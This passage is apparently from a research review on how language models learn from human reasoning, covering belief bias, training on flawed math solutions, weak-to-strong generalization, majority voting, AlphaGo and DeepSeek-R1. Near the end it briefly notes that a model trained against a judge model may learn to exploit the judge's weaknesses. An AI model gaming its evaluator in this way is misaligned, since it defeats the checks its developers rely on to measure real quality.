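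Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. They averaged a network's internal activity when it labeled arguments valid and subtracted the average when it labeled them invalid. The difference is a direction in which the activity shifts as the network's answer changes from invalid to valid. They found a second direction in the same way for statements the network labeled true or false. The two directions were substantially alike, with a similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Pushing the activity along the truth direction could reverse the network's answer on whether an argument was valid. Models in which the two directions were more alike also had more belief bias.

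Writing out the steps reduced the bias but did not make the two directions less alike. The models therefore still seem to confuse "valid" with "true", but the written steps help them reach the right verdict. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the confusion comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. Like the second explanation from Lampinen and colleagues, this would make belief bias a side effect of learning from accurate writing.

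### The best models of 2025 and 2026

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three more versions of each by swapping the premises, replacing the words with nonsense, or doing both. The task was to determine whether the given conclusion followed.

Six models scored above 95%, and four of these, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, reached at least 99%. Those four were less than 2 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. They gave the same verdict on all four versions of a syllogism about 96% to 99% of the time, so the order of the premises and the meaning of the words made little difference. These models judged a given conclusion, whereas the test of order that PaLM 2 failed required choosing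 one.

The few errors these four models made were also unlike most human errors. In nearly all of them, the model rejected a valid argument, whereas people more often accept conclusions that do not follow.

Twelve of the 14 models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed, by as much as 47 points, but for some of them the measure exaggerates belief bias. Poddar and colleagues count conclusions about nonsense words as unbelievable, so unbelievable conclusions outnumber believable ones by 122 to 38. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% where logic and belief agree and 26% where they conflict, which would look like a bias of 52 points. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking accepted only 43% of the valid arguments and almost none of the invalid ones. Rejecting that many valid arguments, regardless of whether their conclusions were believable, would produce a gap of about 30 points, and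 the model's reported bias was 28. Its main fault was rejecting too many valid arguments, which is neither belief bias nor a typical human error.

When Poddar and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with the believability of the conclusions, the best models scored only about 52%. Little follows from this, for the reason given above. The researchers had asked the models about validity, and a perfect logician would score 51% on that comparison.

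No people took this test, so it does not show by how much the best models beat them. Its scores cannot be compared with those from the nine-option test that people and PaLM 2 both took, because guessing would score about 50% on this test and much less on that one. The results also do not show the effect of imitation alone, because developers had trained these models further after pretraining, in several cases with reinforcement learning.

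Belief bias remained a problem in 2026, at least for smaller models. That year SemEval, a series of language technology competitions, included a contest to reduce it, and the organizers wrote that no existing method fully solved the problem. Some entries came close. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with only 7 billion parameters on syllogisms in which abstract placeholders replaced the names of real things. It reached 96.3% accuracy, with a content effect of 2.15 on the contest's scale. But the model was trained on correct verdicts, so it was not imitating people's judgments.

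Diallo combined five classifiers built from three larger models and used a logic program to settle the cases where they disagreed. Diallo expected disagreement to reveal errors caused by believability. The system reached 94.3% accuracy, but it cannot catch errors from a bias that all five classifiers share, because they will agree on the wrong answer and the logic program will not be used.

Other human biases have proved more persistent. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with a human control group in English, Hebrew and Russian. It found the models significantly more accurate than people on the Wason task, except for ChatGPT in Russian. But the models still showed signs of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Their answers to questions about word frequency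 also varied with the language of the prompt. The availability bias may have survived because estimating frequency, unlike solving a logic puzzle, has no rules that a model can apply step by step.

### Intuitive errors that appeared and then vanished

The cognitive reflection test consists of questions that bring a wrong answer to mind at once. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Semantic illusions also prompt a wrong answer, but through their wording. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two and fail to notice that the ark was Noah's.

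Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave problems of both kinds to successive OpenAI models. As the models grew larger and more fluent, they increasingly gave the intuitive wrong answers that people give. But the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT mostly avoided these errors. In an earlier version of the study, Hagendorff and Fabi called this behaviour "hyperrational".

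We would expect the first half of this result if better imitation means copying human errors more faithfully. The second half has at least three possible explanations.

Hagendorff and colleagues found that ChatGPT remained accurate when they prevented it from writing out its reasoning. Writing out the steps, as it often did, could have helped it catch the intuitive error, but this can explain at most part of its accuracy.

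Further training is another possible explanation, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and to give answers that people rated highly. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, however, the two instruction-trained models did not have consistently smaller content effects than the others. This is some evidence against the idea that instruction training alone reduces content effects, but ChatGPT's training differed in other ways, and it was tested on different puzzles.

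ChatGPT may also have been trained on such puzzles. Hagendorff and colleagues designed their own set, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized the answers. But books and websites often explain the bat-and-ball puzzle, and a model trained on those explanations could learn to reject the obvious answer to any question of that form. It would then be imitating the people who explain the puzzle rather than those who fall for it. Researchers could test this with puzzles that look like the classic ones but whose obvious answer is correct. A model that had learned to reason would accept that answer, while one that had learned to reject obvious answers would often get it wrong.

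Many errors that models made at this time were unlike human errors. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the wrong answers several models gave on classic psychological tasks did not come from known human biases. GPT-3.5 gave biased human-like answers most often, in only 21.7% of cases. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters gave human-like answers, whether right or wrong, in only 8.3% of cases. When such a model improves, it may be making fewer mistakes of its own kind rather than fewer of those it learned from people.

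### Centaur, a model trained to choose as people do

The models above learned from all kinds of text, including textbooks that explain the fallacies. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on people's decisions, using written records of 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They trained the model, called Centaur, to predict what each person chose, whether or not it was the best choice. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did, and in nearly every experiment it also outperformed models that psychologists had designed for the task.

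Centaur's training rewards it for reproducing people's errors, as in the earlier example of the dropped minus sign. At temperature 1, a version of Centaur that imitated the participants perfectly would err as often as they did, and near temperature 0 it would always make any error that most of them made.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova et al., 2025) argues that Centaur predicts people well but behaves differently from them when it takes part in an experiment by itself. Prediction is easier because the model sees each person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people typically recall about seven. Centaur learned to reproduce many of people's choices without acquiring the limited memory that causes some of their mistakes.

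## Training on written mathematical solutions, correct and flawed

A worked solution to a mathematics problem shows much more of a person's reasoning than the records of choices that Centaur learned from. Developers fine-tune language models on thousands of such solutions, and a model may learn the writer's method, only the writer's style, or the writer's mistakes as well. Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can swap correct solutions for flawed ones and measure the effect on new problems. In some cases, models have learned more from wrong solutions by other models than from correct solutions by people.

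### One problem written three ways

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 algebra problems from MATH, varying only the written solutions. The table shows three shortened solutions to one problem, about the distance between the points (0, 15) and (8, 0), along with the model's accuracy on new algebra problems after training on each kind of solution. Length is in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads.

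| Writer | Solution | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | By the distance formula, $\sqrt{(8-0)^2+(0-15)^2}=\sqrt{64+225}=17$. | 162 | 20.6% |
| GPT-4 | The general formula is $d=\sqrt{(x_2-x_1)^2+(y_2-y_1)^2}$. Here $d=\sqrt{(8-0)^2+(0-15)^2}=\sqrt{64+225}=\sqrt{289}=17$. | 327 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4, writing out every step | The same, with numbered steps for naming the coordinates, substituting, subtracting, squaring and so on. | 452 | 23.9% |

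The person leaves out the general formula and the line with $\sqrt{289}$, and a human reader hardly notices. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) argue in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* that such gaps make expert solutions hard for a model to learn from. If the solution jumps from $\sqrt{64+225}$ to 17, the model is trained to write 17 without first writing 289, so it must either add and take the root within the fixed computation it has for one token, or guess. Polished solutions also leave out false starts, so they contain no examples of someone noticing an error and going back.

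The longest solutions in the table were not the best ones to learn from, so missing steps cannot be the whole explanation. Ren and colleagues propose that a model also learns better from familiar text. They measure familiarity by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each point. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would predict. Solutions by other language models had much lower perplexity than solutions by people.

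To separate wording from content, they had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions and trained Mistral on a more familiar and a less familiar version, which were meant to contain the same reasoning. Mistral's accuracy on algebra was 30.3% after training on the more familiar version (perplexity 2.1) and 23.1% after training on the less familiar one (perplexity 4.7). On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it was 60.0% and 54.7%. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference on algebra, with accuracies of 15.3% and 13.1%.

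In another test, Mistral wrote its own solutions and GPT-4 corrected the errors, changing as little as possible. Training on the corrected solutions led to a score of 31.4% on algebra, slightly higher than training on GPT-4's own solutions, even though GPT-4 often left some errors in place. So a learner may fail to pick up a method from people partly because of how those people write.

### Making expert solutions usable

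Mendes and colleagues tried to keep the experts' reasoning while removing the gaps. They collected 417 past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest, with solutions from an online community. They chose only problems that the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. A second set contained 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team.

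Fine-tuning Qwen directly on the contest solutions raised its score on those problems but lowered it on new ones, so it had not learned how to find solutions itself.

In the first of the method's two stages, the model reads each problem with its human solution and rewrites the argument in its own words, filling in what the expert skipped. The new versions are about four times as long. But a model that has already seen the answer may force the derivation to reach it. In one case, the model ignored the irrational part of a number it had derived because the given answer had none.

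The second stage discourages such cheating by comparing the student with two frozen copies of the original model. One copy sees the full human solution. The other sees only a list of numbers and expressions from it, so it tends to jump from one result to the next. Training minimizes, over all the tokens $t$ in a solution,

$$\sum_t \Big[D(\text{student}_t\,\|\,\text{full}_t)-\gamma\,D(\text{student}_t\,\|\,\text{list}_t)\Big]$$

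Here $D$ measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are. The first term pulls the student towards the copy that was given the reasoning, and the second, weighted by $\gamma = 0.1$, pushes it away from the copy that was given only the results.

Mendes and colleagues report gains of up to 31% in pass@128 from fewer than 1,000 expert solutions. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, while pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt. The two can differ enormously. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three contest-style tests were:

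| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@128 before | pass@128 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% | 4.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% | 6.4% | 33.5% | 37.8% |

The model could reach answers that it had almost never reached before, but it was no more reliable on a single try, so this gain doesn't support the argument about slips. The method did improve reliability on simpler puzzles, raising pass@1 from 13.5% to 20.6% on small mazes after training on 500 examples.

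The evidence that the skill carried over to other subjects is weaker. After training on the olympiad proofs, Qwen3 gained between about one and three points in pass@128 on graduate-level science questions, depending on how much it could write before answering. But those questions are multiple-choice, so 128 guesses will nearly always include the right option, and accuracy on a single try barely changed.

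### Wrong answers with mostly right steps

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared correct human solutions with solutions by a larger language model, including ones that ended in a wrong answer. They had Google's Gemma-2-27B solve each training problem 64 times and, where it reached both right and wrong answers, picked one solution of each kind at random. They then fine-tuned smaller models on each set of solutions. The table shows the best accuracy each model reached on new problems. The first row is for the original models, with four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

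| Solutions used for training | Gemma 2B, MATH | Gemma 2B, GSM8K | Llama 8B, MATH | Llama 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 25% | 19% | 39% |
| Human, all correct | 17% | 29% | 19% | 39% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% | 38% | 22% | 58% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% | 40% | 23% | 59% |

Training on human solutions improved these models little more than showing them four examples did. On GSM8K, training on the solutions with wrong answers led to accuracy 11 and 20 points higher than training on the human solutions.

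The MATH results are weaker than they look. Gemma's two-point lead is about ten of the test's 500 problems, and the scores compared are the best from training runs whose results varied. On average, Llama scored 15% on MATH after training on the wrong-answer solutions and 17% after training on the human ones. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could already solve 53% of MATH, did slightly better with human solutions than with Gemma's.

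Wrong solutions may help because they can contain correct reasoning. One of the training problems asks how many ways a student can choose four courses from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The answer is 9. In one solution, Gemma reached 9 by luck, because it counted the same three programmes, those with both mathematics courses, three times. In another, it correctly separated the programmes with both mathematics courses, only algebra and only geometry, but miscounted the ways to choose two of the other three courses as 6 instead of 3, and so answered 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

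A filter that checks only final answers would keep a solution that reaches the right answer by a faulty method and discard one that uses a sound method but gets the wrong answer because of a slip. This seems to happen fairly often. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with right answers and ten with wrong answers. They found faulty reasoning in four of the solutions with right answers and only minor problems in six of those with wrong answers.

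Models tolerated much less of a different kind of flaw. The researchers asked Gemma for solutions that were wrong throughout. In one problem, a recipe uses 24 lemons for 32 gallons of lemonade, and the task is to find how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and gets 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers trained the 2B model on a mixture of such solutions and Gemma's ones that reached the right answer.

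| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The model did about as well when a quarter of its training solutions were flawed as it did when trained on human-written solutions. When all of them were flawed, it did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12% without examples. The image classifiers described earlier coped with far higher proportions of random wrong labels.

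*Shape of Thought* is subtitled "When Distribution Matters More Than Correctness in Reasoning Tasks", where "distribution" means how close the text is to what the model itself would write. The results only partly support this claim. Gemma paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, and training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for the 2B model and from 30% to 37% for a 9B model. These scores were higher than those from either kind of model-written solution. However, one published paraphrase also states the formula for the area of a circle, which the human solution used without stating, so the paraphrases may have filled gaps as well as changed the wording.

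Correctness mattered a great deal when the same model had written both the right-answer and the wrong-answer solutions. On the Countdown puzzle, in which the solver must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, the three small models scored 34% to 38% after training on the right-answer solutions and 16% to 21% after training on the wrong-answer ones.

### Counting wrong steps instead of wrong answers

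He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, tested the same idea on a larger scale. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on about 42,000 solutions to hard problems from competitions and entrance exams, and replaced between 0% and 100% of them with wrong ones. Accuracy on MATH varied by only 4.6 points across that range. The model did better when trained on a set with 90% wrong answers than when trained on correct solutions to easier parts of the same problems.

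They then took the wrong solutions from other models, and the results changed sharply. Training on solutions from GPT-4o-mini, 90% of them wrong, gave 44.8% accuracy on MATH. Training on solutions from one version of Cohere's Command-R gave 32.8%, although slightly fewer of them were wrong.

To explain the gap, He and colleagues read 60 wrong solutions from each of five models and counted the bad steps by hand. They called a step bad if it was illogical or irrelevant, but not if its only fault was using a wrong number from an earlier step. The step error rate was 11.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 30.2% for Llama-3-70B, 34.7% for GPT-3.5, and 40.0% and 62.6% for two versions of Command-R. The hard problems took about 13 steps on average, so a solution of that length would have one or two bad steps at the lowest rate and about eight at the highest.

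In a further comparison, each set also included correct solutions to the easier parts. Accuracy on MATH was 46.8% with GPT-4o-mini's solutions, 31.2% with Llama's and 24.6% with the worst Command-R version's, falling as the step error rate rose.

Five teachers is a small sample, though, and they differ in more than their step error rates. Some may write in a style more familiar to the student, which Ren and colleagues showed to matter. The experiments by He and colleagues did not vary the number of bad steps while keeping the writer the same. The mixtures with thoroughly flawed solutions come closer to such a test because Gemma wrote all of them. In those mixtures, accuracy fell as the amount of bad reasoning increased.

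Both studies fit the distinction between method and slips. A solution with one bad step still mostly follows the method, but a solution with mostly bad steps contains little of the method to learn. Krestnikov's results also fit this distinction, since small models did worse after training on a consistent false rule than after training on random errors.

### Mistakes with their corrections attached

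A written mistake can also be useful if the writer corrects it on the page. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*, trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems. Before each step of a solution, they had a fixed probability of inserting a wrong step, such as an attempt to calculate something from a number not yet known. They followed each wrong step with a marker for going back and then the right step.

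Models trained on error-free solutions reached 78% accuracy on problems longer than those in training. With the same amount of training, accuracy rose to 94% when the probability of inserting an error into the solutions was one half.

The trained models made few mistakes, although a faithful copy of such solutions might be expected to make one at every other step. One likely reason is that the wrong steps varied widely, so the most probable next step was usually a correct one. The models also learned to go back when they made a mistake. The training is still imitation, since the model only predicts text, but whoever prepares the text must know which steps are wrong.

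Ye and colleagues also trained a model on error-free solutions and added the corrected mistakes only afterward, in a light round of fine-tuning. This model did not gain the same benefit, and they concluded that correcting errors is a separate skill from reasoning without making them.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*, used mistakes differently, to find the few words that decide an answer. The student model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the teacher was ChatGPT. The training problems covered many kinds of reasoning as well as arithmetic. In one problem, there are two magenta phone chargers and three silver ones on the floor, and someone removes everything magenta. A student trained in the ordinary way copied the teacher's phrasing almost word for word, but then said that two silver chargers were left instead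 of three.

The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write a correct and an incorrect version of each solution, keeping the two as similar as possible. A program found the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other, about 4.7% of the text. Training then raised the probability of words found only in the correct version and slightly lowered the probability of words found only in the incorrect one.

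Average accuracy over five sets of reasoning questions was 41.8% after ordinary training, 44.3% when the researchers added corrected versions of the teacher's wrong solutions, and 46.5% when they also added the paired training. About half of the gain therefore came from the added correct solutions. The edits are only a rough guide to which steps matter, because some may only change the wording.

### Can a student beat its teacher?

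In most of these experiments, the student stayed well below whoever wrote its solutions. Experiments in which a weak model teaches a stronger one are a more direct test. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small OpenAI models answer questions and then fine-tuned larger models on those answers, mistakes included. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

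$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the accuracy of the strong student trained on the teacher's answers, and $c$ is the accuracy of the same student trained on correct answers. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student recovers half of the gap between $w$ and $c$. A value above zero means the student beat its teacher.

Student models usually outperformed the weaker models that taught them. On a collection of language tasks, GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 recovered nearly 80% of the gap between the teacher's performance and what GPT-4 achieved when trained on correct answers. To get this result, the researchers added a training term that reinforced GPT-4's own answers even when they differed from the teacher's. Results were poorer on chess puzzles when the teacher was much weaker than the student. On predicting which chatbot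 replies people prefer, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

Most of the student's advantage comes from what it learned in pretraining. From the weak teacher's answers, it mainly learns which task to perform. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic, because the pretraining text contains many examples of people doing similar tasks well. There would be no such examples for tasks that no person can do. They also warn that stronger students might become better at copying the teacher's errors.

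Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how much a student can gain in a simplified case. Suppose that the functions the student can learn include the true one, and that any blend of two of them is also one it can learn. If training minimizes the squared difference from the teacher's answers, then

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}$$

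where the misfit is the remaining squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The student is guaranteed to improve only by as much as it fails to imitate. If it can reproduce the teacher's mistakes perfectly, the misfit is zero and so is the guaranteed gain. A random slip is hard to express as a rule, so the student misses it, while a simple fallacy is easy to learn.

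In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) proved within their own theoretical model that plain fine-tuning of a strong model on a weaker model's answers has basic limits. They proposed having the strong model rewrite those answers before learning from them.

A teacher can also help because it knows something the student will not. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) describes LEAP, a method in which the teacher sees hidden information about a task while correcting the student's actions, such as where a missing object is in a simulated house. The student then has to act without that information. Llama-3-8B trained this way outperformed GPT-4o, the model that had taught it. But GPT-4o had the hidden information only while teaching, so the student was not compared with the better-informed teacher whose corrections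 it had copied.

The same problem affects the study by Dai and colleagues, where the student appeared to outperform its teacher, ChatGPT. On new problems of the kind used in training, the student scored 60.9% and ChatGPT scored 42.7%. But ChatGPT scored 73.1% when its prompt included a few worked examples, and its prompt had also included such examples when it wrote the student's training solutions.

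### Style without ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case that this kind of copying is shallow, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding that the conversations did not cover well, the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Imitation had made their answers sound confident and well organized, and the raters had missed the errors. More imitation data helped much less than starting from a better base model.

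The student that miscounted the chargers is a small example of the same failure. If style is easier to copy than ability, a model trained on human reasoning might sound like a careful mathematician but make more mistakes than one would.

Later results make the general version of this objection hard to maintain. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, a model DeepSeek had trained largely by reinforcement learning. The smaller models received no reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, where a program checks only the final number, so style doesn't affect the score, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems on a single try. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 55.5%, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, the resulting model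 solved 47%.

These student models started from base models trained on more mathematics than the ones used in 2023. They copied long solutions that included checking and backtracking, whereas the 2023 students had learned mostly from finished answers. The newer students' training examples also covered the kind of problem in the test. Gudibande and colleagues' narrower finding, that imitation worked better when the data concentrated on one task, therefore still stands.

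R1 solved 79.8% of the same problems, so even the 32-billion-parameter student made more errors than its teacher. The student's score also did not come from imitation alone, because DeepSeek had discarded R1's wrong solutions to the reasoning problems before training the student on the rest.

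## Removing mistakes with voting and reward

DeepSeek trained its smaller models on R1's solutions, and it could remove the wrong ones first only because it knew the answers. Without an answer key, developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and take a majority vote. They can also check every attempt and train the model to make the successful ones more likely. This kind of training had its first famous success in the board game Go.

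### Go with and without human games

Google's DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo on imitation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes training a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move. The network predicted the move correctly in 57% of the positions it had not seen.

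They then made a copy of this network and improved it by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made each of its moves slightly more likely, and after a loss, slightly less likely. This also makes good moves in lost games less likely, but good moves turn up more often in wins, so over many games they become more likely overall. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulates 100,000 continuations before each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

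The finished AlphaGo looks ahead, using a network to suggest which moves to explore. The imitating network worked better for this than the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move.

AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. The next year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It was given only the rules and began with random moves. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations guided by its neural network, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. The network was then trained to predict the search's choices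 and the winner of the game. In effect, it imitated a slower, more thorough version of itself, and each round of imitation made the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers had also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had never used.

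A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but also human games and hand-designed features, so we can't tell from the match how much the human games contributed to its disadvantage. Master had already beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not prevent it from surpassing human players once it also learned from winning and losing.

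Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from looking ahead. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its most likely move without searching.

### Voting among a model's own attempts

A game of Go ends with a winner, but a language model's answer to a question comes with no verdict. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed how much a model could improve without one. Their method, self-consistency, is a majority vote among one model's attempts at the same problem:

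1. Show the model a few problems with worked solutions written by people, so that it writes out its own steps.
2. Draw 40 solutions to the new problem at a moderate temperature, such as 0.7, so that they differ.
3. Read the final answer from each solution and ignore the reasoning.
4. Give the most common answer.

In symbols, if $a_i$ is the answer from attempt $i$ out of $m$, the method picks

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb 1(a_i=a)$$

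where $\mathbb 1(a_i=a)$ is 1 if attempt $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18, and a model reaches it in 30% of its attempts. The other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. In 40 attempts, 18 will get about 12 votes and each wrong answer about three, so the vote will nearly always be right.

Now suppose the model misreads the question in the same way in 40% of its attempts and answers 26. With 40 attempts, this wrong answer will get about 16 votes and the right answer about 12. The vote will be right a little over a fifth of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. With thousands of attempts, it will almost never be right.

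Wang and colleagues expected the first situation to be more common, because different correct solutions all end in the same answer, while incorrect ones are less likely to match. They compared the vote with a single solution written by choosing the most likely word at each point. The table gives their results on GSM8K (the grade-school word problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions).

| Model | GSM8K, one solution | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, one solution | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
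|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.1% | 7.3% | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 17.1% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

The vote helped every model on both tests, but it helped less on the yes-or-no questions, where all wrong attempts give the same answer and a vote can succeed only if the model is right more than half the time. The researchers did no further training and checked no answers before voting, so the improvement came from what the models had already learned. It suggests that many of their errors on word problems were independent from one attempt to the next.

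The single solutions in this comparison were already generated at a temperature near zero, the setting that acted as a majority vote in chess. But a chess program chooses one move, while a solution is a long series of choices. Suppose the 30% of attempts that are correct in the example follow six different routes to 18, each with a probability of 5%, while each wrong answer has one route with a probability of 7%. The most likely text then ends in a wrong answer, even though 18 is by far the most likely answer. Voting on answers avoids this problem because it counts all six routes toward 18.

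### Rewarding the right attempts

Voting requires many attempts at every question because it does not change the model. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers trains the model itself, but it requires problems whose results a program can verify, such as a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer or code that must pass certain tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the details of one such method. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and a program gives each solution a reward $r_i$ for a correct answer, along with a smaller matter of form, a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Each solution then gets a score relative to the others in its group:

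$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. To see what this does to the problem that the model solves 30% of the time, take ten attempts, of which three are right, and ignore the reward for form. The mean reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.46. Each right solution scores (1 − 0.3)/0.46 = 1.53, and each wrong one scores −0.65. Training makes the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the scores. After many such rounds on many problems, the model might solve this one 90% of the time.

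A wrong answer gets the same score however common it is. If four of the seven wrong attempts share the same misreading, all four score −0.65. Reward can therefore remove a shared error that a vote would have kept, but only if someone supplies the right answer, so the method is no longer imitation alone.

Like a filter that checks only final answers, the method can reward bad reasoning. If all the attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce, so the model must already succeed occasionally.

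DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying this method to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the final figure as 71.0%.) A majority vote raised accuracy further, to 86.7%. Both the single-attempt and majority-vote scores are well above the human contestants' average. The gain from voting shows that some of R1-Zero's remaining errors varied from attempt to attempt.

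R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. It became more reliable partly by doing more work on each problem, not only by making fewer slips in the same steps, and the extra work made it slower.

Because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, and the resulting model solved 59.0% of the AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%, and further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8%. Imitating a few thousand suitable examples therefore achieved much of what reward had achieved in R1-Zero.

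*DeepSeek-R1* argues that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance at the level of the examples, partly because written solutions often leave out reflection and checking. But while AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, R1-Zero started from a base model that, according to the paper, had seen a great deal of mathematics and code, including written reasoning, and some web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The paper says this exposure enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick the good ones.

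The method is also hard to extend to tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing. A second model can act as a judge, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. DeepSeek therefore used no model judge for reasoning problems. It did use model judges for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

### Fewer steps than the search it copied

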